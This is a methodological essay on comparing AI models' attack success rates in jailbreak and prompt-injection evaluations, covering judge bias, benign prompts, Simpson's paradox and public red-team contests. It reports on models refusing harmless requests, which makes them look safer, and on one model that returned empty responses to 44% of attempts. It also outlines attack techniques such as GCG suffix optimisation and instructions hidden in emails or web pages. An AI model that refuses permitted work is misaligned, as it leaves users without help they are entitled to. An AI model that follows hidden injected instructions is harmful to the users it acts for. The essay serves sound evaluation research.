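*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this on exam questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate in biology than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave a gap near zero, but with an interval from −64 to 53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true gap.

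The judge in that case did little better than chance on Gemma's answers. Its TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, on a scale where a perfect judge gets 1 and one that guesses gets 0. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each model and drawing weaker conclusions when it is low or differs between models.

An evaluator who only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit can use a similar adjustment. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report and leaves the observed rate unadjusted. With the error rates assumed for A and B, a limit of 25% on the true rate becomes a limit on the observed ASR of about 34% for A and 26% for B.

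The simplest solution for a test this small is for a person to read all 208 flagged responses. In the example, the reader would reject 48 of A's and 16 of B's, leaving 72 for each. Both rates would be 18% instead of 20%, because the reader wouldn't see the successful attacks that the judge missed. The comparison would still be right as long as the judge missed the same share for both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a similar correction by multiplying each ASR by the share of flagged responses that people confirm. In one comparison of attacks, this moved the attack that had ranked first to last place.

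### Prompts that ask for nothing harmful

Even with a perfect judge, a test isn't valid if its prompts are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote for their jailbreak study, ten for each of 16 categories of use that AI companies prohibit. When sent only once and without disguise, the requests had a baseline success rate of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories.

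Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful. The adult-content category included requests for dating-app tips and for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering these wouldn't violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten requests about political activities with the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. Complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many began with "Can you", so a model could say it was able to do a task without doing it. For example, when asked whether it could generate policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 only asked for more details. It refused the one clearly prohibited request, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Yet Chu and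 colleagues had singled out political activities as the category where jailbreaks worked best on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with success rates above 80%.

Harmless prompts distort a comparison when one model is more cautious than the other. Suppose 40 of the 400 prompts were harmless, and A answered 36 of them while B answered 4. Counting these answers as failures would account for the whole difference of 32, and each model would have failed on 84 of the other 360 prompts. B would look safer only because it refused more harmless prompts, and adding more prompts written the same way would not correct the error.

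*GuidedBench* (2025) screens out supposedly harmful questions whose answers would serve almost as well for a benign question. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that nearly all developers want their models to refuse. AdvBench, a popular dataset, includes questions about drugs that are legal in some places, for example, so a model whose developer deliberately allows such questions will appear less safe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) points out that people in different cultures judge the same content differently, so complete agreement is unlikely.

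If a single model has a higher ASR for adult content than for crime, that may only mean that the adult-content prompts were easier to comply with. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

Many datasets are also too small for close comparisons. Beyer and colleagues found that jailbreak datasets typically contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies use only 40 or 50 of these, often without explaining the selection. Using more prompts would reduce sampling error, but other researchers would still need to know which prompts a study used to compare their results with it fairly.

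### Small differences in how testers run an attack

Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, GCG, on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups. GCG adds a string of characters to a request and keeps changing the string to make the model more likely to comply. They used 100 requests from HarmBench and counted a request as a success if any version of the string worked.

| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference setup | 77% |
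| A popular software library's default message format | 85% |
| The standard GCG software's filter for unusable strings | 78% |
| Characters outside basic English text allowed | 73% |
| Model compressed to save memory | 71% |
| No system message (the developer's standing instructions) | 47% |

Among the setups with a system message, the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. With only 100 requests, some of that range could be due to chance. An unpaired test of the highest and lowest rates gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for the ten possible pairs of setups. The drop to 47% without a system message is much too large to be due to chance.

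A single space had a similarly large effect on Llama 2 7B, which begins every response with a space that isn't displayed. GCG tries to make the model start its response with a particular phrase, and the ASR fell from 91% to 63% when the software left the space out of that phrase. The mistake produces no error message, so testers who made it with only one of two models could easily conclude that that model was safer.

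Even a correct attack may suit one model better than another. Most attacks of this type are designed to make the model begin its response with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues found large differences in how naturally models begin that way when answering a harmless request. A model that usually agrees with different wording is harder to push toward that phrase, so it may look more robust than it is.

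A and B answered prompts that the testers had already written, so the space and the target phrase wouldn't affect them. But the testers would still need to check the message format, the system message and any compression for both models.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are meaningfully comparable if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying attack success probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures the probability it is supposed to estimate.

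Comparing one attempt with 392 attempts violates the first condition, however accurate the measurements are. A biased judge, a harmless prompt or the missing space violates the second. Giving a system message to only one model could violate either. If the testers deliberately gave one to A and not to B, they would be measuring two different things, though the comparison might still make sense if customers use the models that way. If they left it out for B by accident, B's rate would be a bad measurement of what they meant to test.

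A comparison can treat both models identically and still fail these conditions. If B's developer had trained it on the test prompts, the same test would no longer measure the same thing for both models. A comparison can also meet the conditions without identical treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which requires one definition but different procedures for English and French.

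Both models had one attempt at each of the same prompts, so the test of A and B meets the first condition if the settings were also the same. To establish the second condition, someone has to read the prompts and check the judge's verdicts separately for each model.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that earlier critiques of this kind don't quantify how much evidence is missing or show where more data would help. For the biased judge in the example, the typical error in the gap combines the 8-point bias with the standard error of 2.4 points, giving √(8² + 2.4²), or 8.4 points. Testing 40,000 prompts instead of 400 would lower it only to 8.0. Having people label 200 extra responses per model and correcting each rate separately would lower it to about 4.9.

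### What small or imperfect tests are good for

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from these conditions when it serves as an "existence proof", meaning that it only aims to show that a failure is possible. If a model writes working malware once and an expert confirms it, the model can fail in that way, even if the prompt was unusual and the judge is unreliable. The developer can then start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is. But finding one such failure in A and one in B wouldn't show which model is more vulnerable.

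Beyer and colleagues also present the case against their own recommendations. Some attacks require hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so insisting on large datasets would shut out researchers with small budgets. A small test can be enough when the effect is large, and one study used only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model almost always succeed. Similarly, 100 well-chosen questions can closely approximate a model's score on an exam with more than 15,000. Imperfect automated judges may also be acceptable, because people can't read millions of responses and machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements.

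These arguments are good for quick research but weaker for close comparisons. Later studies can correct a misleading result in research, but a company choosing between A and B may have only one test. A subset that estimates one model's score to within a few points may also be too small to show which of two similar models is better.

Large gaps are much less likely to come from judge error. If the judge catches the same share of both models' failures and its false-positive rates for the two differ by at most 10 points, it can't make two equally vulnerable models look more than 10 points apart. Judge error of that size could explain the gap between A and B, but not the one NIST reported between DeepSeek's models (94%) and US models (8%).

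Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. If the false-positive rates for A and B were 15% and 5%, checking 100 safe responses from each model would detect the difference about two times in three. Checking 200 from each would detect it about nine times in ten.

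## Comparisons of current models

Models A and B answered identical prompts under identical conditions. Real models in published comparisons rarely do, so it matters who wrote the attacks and how many of each kind each model faced.

### Three Claude models and two kinds of attack

A 2026 red-team study compared three models from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Another language model wrote the attacks, which were based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Two of the four families of attack, adaptive search and iterative refinement, revise a prompt based on the model's response, while persuasion and static obfuscation don't. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, which five language models then judged. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five agreed that it had succeeded.

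The researchers ran only adaptive search and persuasion against all three models, trying each request once per family. (A search could take up to three steps but counted as one attempt.)

| | Adaptive search | Persuasion | Both families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 667 (8.52%) | 235 (3.00%) | 902 (5.76%) |
| Fable 5 | 393 (5.02%) | 33 (0.42%) | 426 (2.72%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 685 (8.75%) | 597 (7.63%) | 1,282 (8.19%) |

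The percentages in the last column are shares of the 15,652 attempts, not of the 7,826 requests. The share of requests that succeeded against Opus 4.8 in at least one family could be from 8.5% to 11.5%, depending on how many succeeded in both.

Under persuasion, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.6 points higher than Opus 4.8's. The published counts don't show how many requests succeeded against both models, but even in the worst case, where none did, McNemar's z is 362/√832, or 12.5. Requests in the same category resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger than this test assumes. Treating each of the ten categories as one cluster raises the standard error to about 1.4 points, and the gap is still about three times that. Ten clusters are too few for a precise answer, but chance in the selection of requests is unlikely to explain the gap.

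Even so, at most 832 of the 7,826 requests (11%) had different outcomes for the two models under persuasion.

Under adaptive search, Fable 5.1's rate was higher by only 18 requests, or 0.2 points. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether the difference is significant, because z could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.2 depending on how many requests succeeded against both models. The counts for each category narrow that range. In cybersecurity, for example, search succeeded on 83 requests against Opus 4.8 and 8 against Fable 5.1, so at most 8 could have succeeded against both. Adding up the smaller count in each category gives at most 474 such requests. That leaves at least 404 that succeeded against only one model, so z is at most 0.9. The difference is therefore not significant, and the 95% interval is at widest about −0.7 to 1.2 points.

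### What differed besides the model

The attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacker model than the attacks on the other two models, so some of the persuasion gap may be due to the difference in attackers rather than in the targets.

The researchers argue that a better attacker should have raised the rates for persuasion and search about equally, whereas persuasion rose far more between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It isn't clear why the effects should be equal. An attacker that writes better first drafts would help persuasion, which gets one try, more than search, which can repair a bad draft. They also write that the difference under search disappears among attempts that got an answer, but their table gives 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

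Their better argument is that the success rate of searches on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5% between the same two models, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause. This shows that the models differ, but not how much of the persuasion gap comes from the model. The researchers could measure that by running the newer attacker on the older models, but they haven't. The comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, since both faced the same attacker.

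The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the four-out-of-five rule. If one judge's vote were enough, the combined rates would be 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges had to agree, the rates would be 1.4% for Opus 4.8 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

Fable 5 also answered far less often, giving an empty response to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. The researchers conclude that Fable 5's advantage under search comes mostly from declining more often. That seems right as a description, but each model answered a different set of requests, so these two success rates aren't directly comparable. For someone who only wants attacks to fail, an empty response is as good as any other refusal. The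 drawback would be in harmless requests that Fable 5 also declines, which this test didn't measure.

### How the mix of attacks changes the ranking

Opus 4.8 had 1,315 confirmed failures across all four attack families, and Fable 5.1 had 1,282 across the only two it was tested on. Opus 4.8's slightly higher total therefore doesn't show that it is more vulnerable.

Dividing by the number of attempts makes the comparison more misleading, but in the other direction. Opus 4.8 faced about 50,000 static obfuscation attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and about 4,300 iterative refinement attempts, of which 333 succeeded. The attack success rate against it over all four families is therefore about 1.9%, less than a quarter of Fable 5.1's 8.2%. On the two families that both models faced, the rates are 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1.

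A pooled rate is a weighted average of the rates for each family. With two families, it is

pooled rate = w × search rate + (1 − w) × persuasion rate,

where w is the share of attempts that use search. If the testers had used different shares for the two models, the ranking could have reversed:

| | Share of attempts using search | Search rate | Persuasion rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
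| Opus 4.8 | 90% | 8.52% | 3.00% | 7.97% |
| Fable 5.1 | 10% | 8.75% | 7.63% | 7.74% |

Fable 5.1 has a higher attack success rate than Opus 4.8 in both attack families but a lower pooled rate. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because most of the attacks on Opus 4.8 are from the family that works better on it.

Giving both models the same mix of requests prevents this paradox, but the ranking can still depend on which mix the testers choose. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. On all other requests, the rates were 5.4% and 8.9%. Opus 4.8 would have had the higher overall rate if cybersecurity had made up more than about 30% of the requests instead of about 9%. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models overall but the least robust on misinformation.

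If a company knows what its attackers will want, it can weight the published rates for each category to match. Otherwise, it has no neutral weighting to use, because the proportions in a test set mostly reflect how many requests its creators wrote for each category.

### Human attackers who choose their targets

In the studies so far, the testers decided which attacks each model would face. In a public contest, the attackers decide. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a large one from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents with simulated tools, to break their rules in 44 specified ways. The organizers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for every model, including these:

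| Model | Successes | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% |
| OpenAI o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| OpenAI o1 | 2,073 | 80,895 | 2.56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

These rates come from different populations of prompts. Participants saw each response immediately and revised their attacks, so the prompts a model received depended on its earlier answers. The results also can't be paired, because nobody gave all the models the same prompts during the contest.

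The number of attempts also depended on the results. The main leaderboard ranked people by unique successes, so they had little reason to keep attacking a model in a way that had already worked. This may be why Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, received far fewer attempts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ASR is then easiest to read as the number of attempts needed per success, which was about 15 for Llama 3.3 70B and about 68 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

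That difference is too large for chance to explain. The difference between the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much less certain. If all the attempts were independent, z would be 2.9, but each participant made many attempts, and some participants are much better than others. With an average of nearly 60 attempts per person on each version, a correlation of only about 0.02 between one person's attempts would make the difference statistically insignificant.

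The near tie between o3 and o1 is also hard to interpret because the organizers added o3 toward the end, when participants had already spent weeks finding out what worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, warns that this may have inflated o3's rate.

The differences between the models may hardly matter to someone facing many determined attackers, because the participants eventually got every model to break its rules in all 44 ways.

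### From a contest to a fixed set of attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform and a follow-up test that replayed some of the contest's attacks on every model. The 464 participants used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while working, such as emails or web pages. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

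The mix of tasks explains part of Gemini's high rate. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it was operating a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it was calling software tools. Three of the other models can't process images, so they weren't tested on the computer scenarios. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

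Dziemian and colleagues give reasons to take the ranking seriously. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, success rates showed no clear relationship to the number of attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the contest. However, successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sped up between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it. One participant used a single template for 63 similar successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, so these aren't 63 independent pieces of evidence.

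For the replay, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the weakest, because Alibaba's Qwen3 VL had a rate of 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier had a rate of 51%.

The replay improved on the contest by giving most models identical attacks. However, those attacks had all worked before on some model, usually a weak one, and this selection affects the results. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A tester who developed prompts only on Qwen3 VL could wrongly conclude that Opus 4.5 was invulnerable.

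*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. Attacks also worked against other models on an average of 82.5% of the tasks where they had worked against GPT-5. For tasks where they had worked against DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, the figure was 39.1%. Some of this asymmetry is arithmetic. In the test of A and B, 56 prompts beat both models, which is 64% of the 88 that beat B but only 47% of the 120 that beat A. Any two models with different attack success rates and some overlap will show this pattern, so it doesn't prove that attacks found on strong models are more ingenious.

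According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest continued with new rounds through August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round. This keeps the test current, but a lower rate in a later round could come from better models, harder scenarios or different participants.

### Rates in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes results from a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

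Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The 0.2-point difference between their results therefore roughly indicates how far two results can differ when the underlying model is the same. Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 is only three times as large. An unpaired test would need nearly 10,000 independent cases per model to detect a true difference between 2.0% and 2.6%, but about 460 to detect one between 2.0% and 5.5%. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is therefore much easier to establish than the ranking of the newer models.

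No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the attack success rate would be 2.9%.

In an earlier system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, as "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents, but the comparison varied between tests of this general kind. On coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and another model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it had the lowest attack success rate recorded up to then, about half that of Opus 4.8. These results are compatible because the tests used different sets of attacks.

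A single model's failure rate can vary even more. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the open contest and 2.5% in the replay. On a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, it failed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Any gap between Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the contest and another model's single-attempt rate on the strong attacks would mostly reflect the difference in attacks.

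A model's vulnerability can depend as much on the task as on the attack, so results from one setting may be of little help in predicting results in another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model was using a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

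### Whether a ranking holds for a new kind of attack

The most robust models seem to rank more consistently across tests than the rest. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates in both Gray Swan contests and in the replay, and Fable 5 had the lowest rate of its group under both search and persuasion. This is some evidence of a general resistance to attack. But the contests and the replay all used the same platform, and the replayed attacks came from the contest, so they aren't three independent tests.

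In other comparisons, the results depended on the kind of attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open models. Four resisted all 100 single-message attacks but failed in 5% to 76% of conversations that spread an attack over several messages, and one of those four did worst of all six in these conversations. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and found that success rates varied greatly from attack to attack, even against the newer models, though a few models were vulnerable to nearly every attack.

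The strength of an attack family doesn't reliably carry over from one model to another either. Static obfuscation succeeded in less than 0.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five attack families on seven small open models and found that obfuscation had the highest pooled success rate and worked at least sometimes on every model. A test made up mostly of obfuscation attacks could separate those small models but would show almost nothing about the two Claude models.

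Prediction is even harder when attackers adapt to a particular model. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%. Those rates may have been accurate for the attacks originally tested, but they didn't apply to attacks designed later to beat the defenses.

The data support a prediction that Fable 5.1 will fail more often than Opus 4.8 against more persuasion attacks of the same kind, by the same attacker models, on similar requests. They don't support a prediction about which model will do worse against a new family of attacks. Fable 5.1 had the higher rate in both families tested, so the flat-prior rule used earlier for new kinds of disguise would give it a (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, chance of doing worse on a third. But one of those two results was a near tie, the attacker models differed, and the two families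 weren't chosen at random. No published result here shows how often a ranking of two close models holds for a new kind of attack, so forecasting which will do worse would be a guess.

Persuasion succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. The newer attacker model may have caused part of the rise, but neither figure is a safe estimate for Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, 2026.
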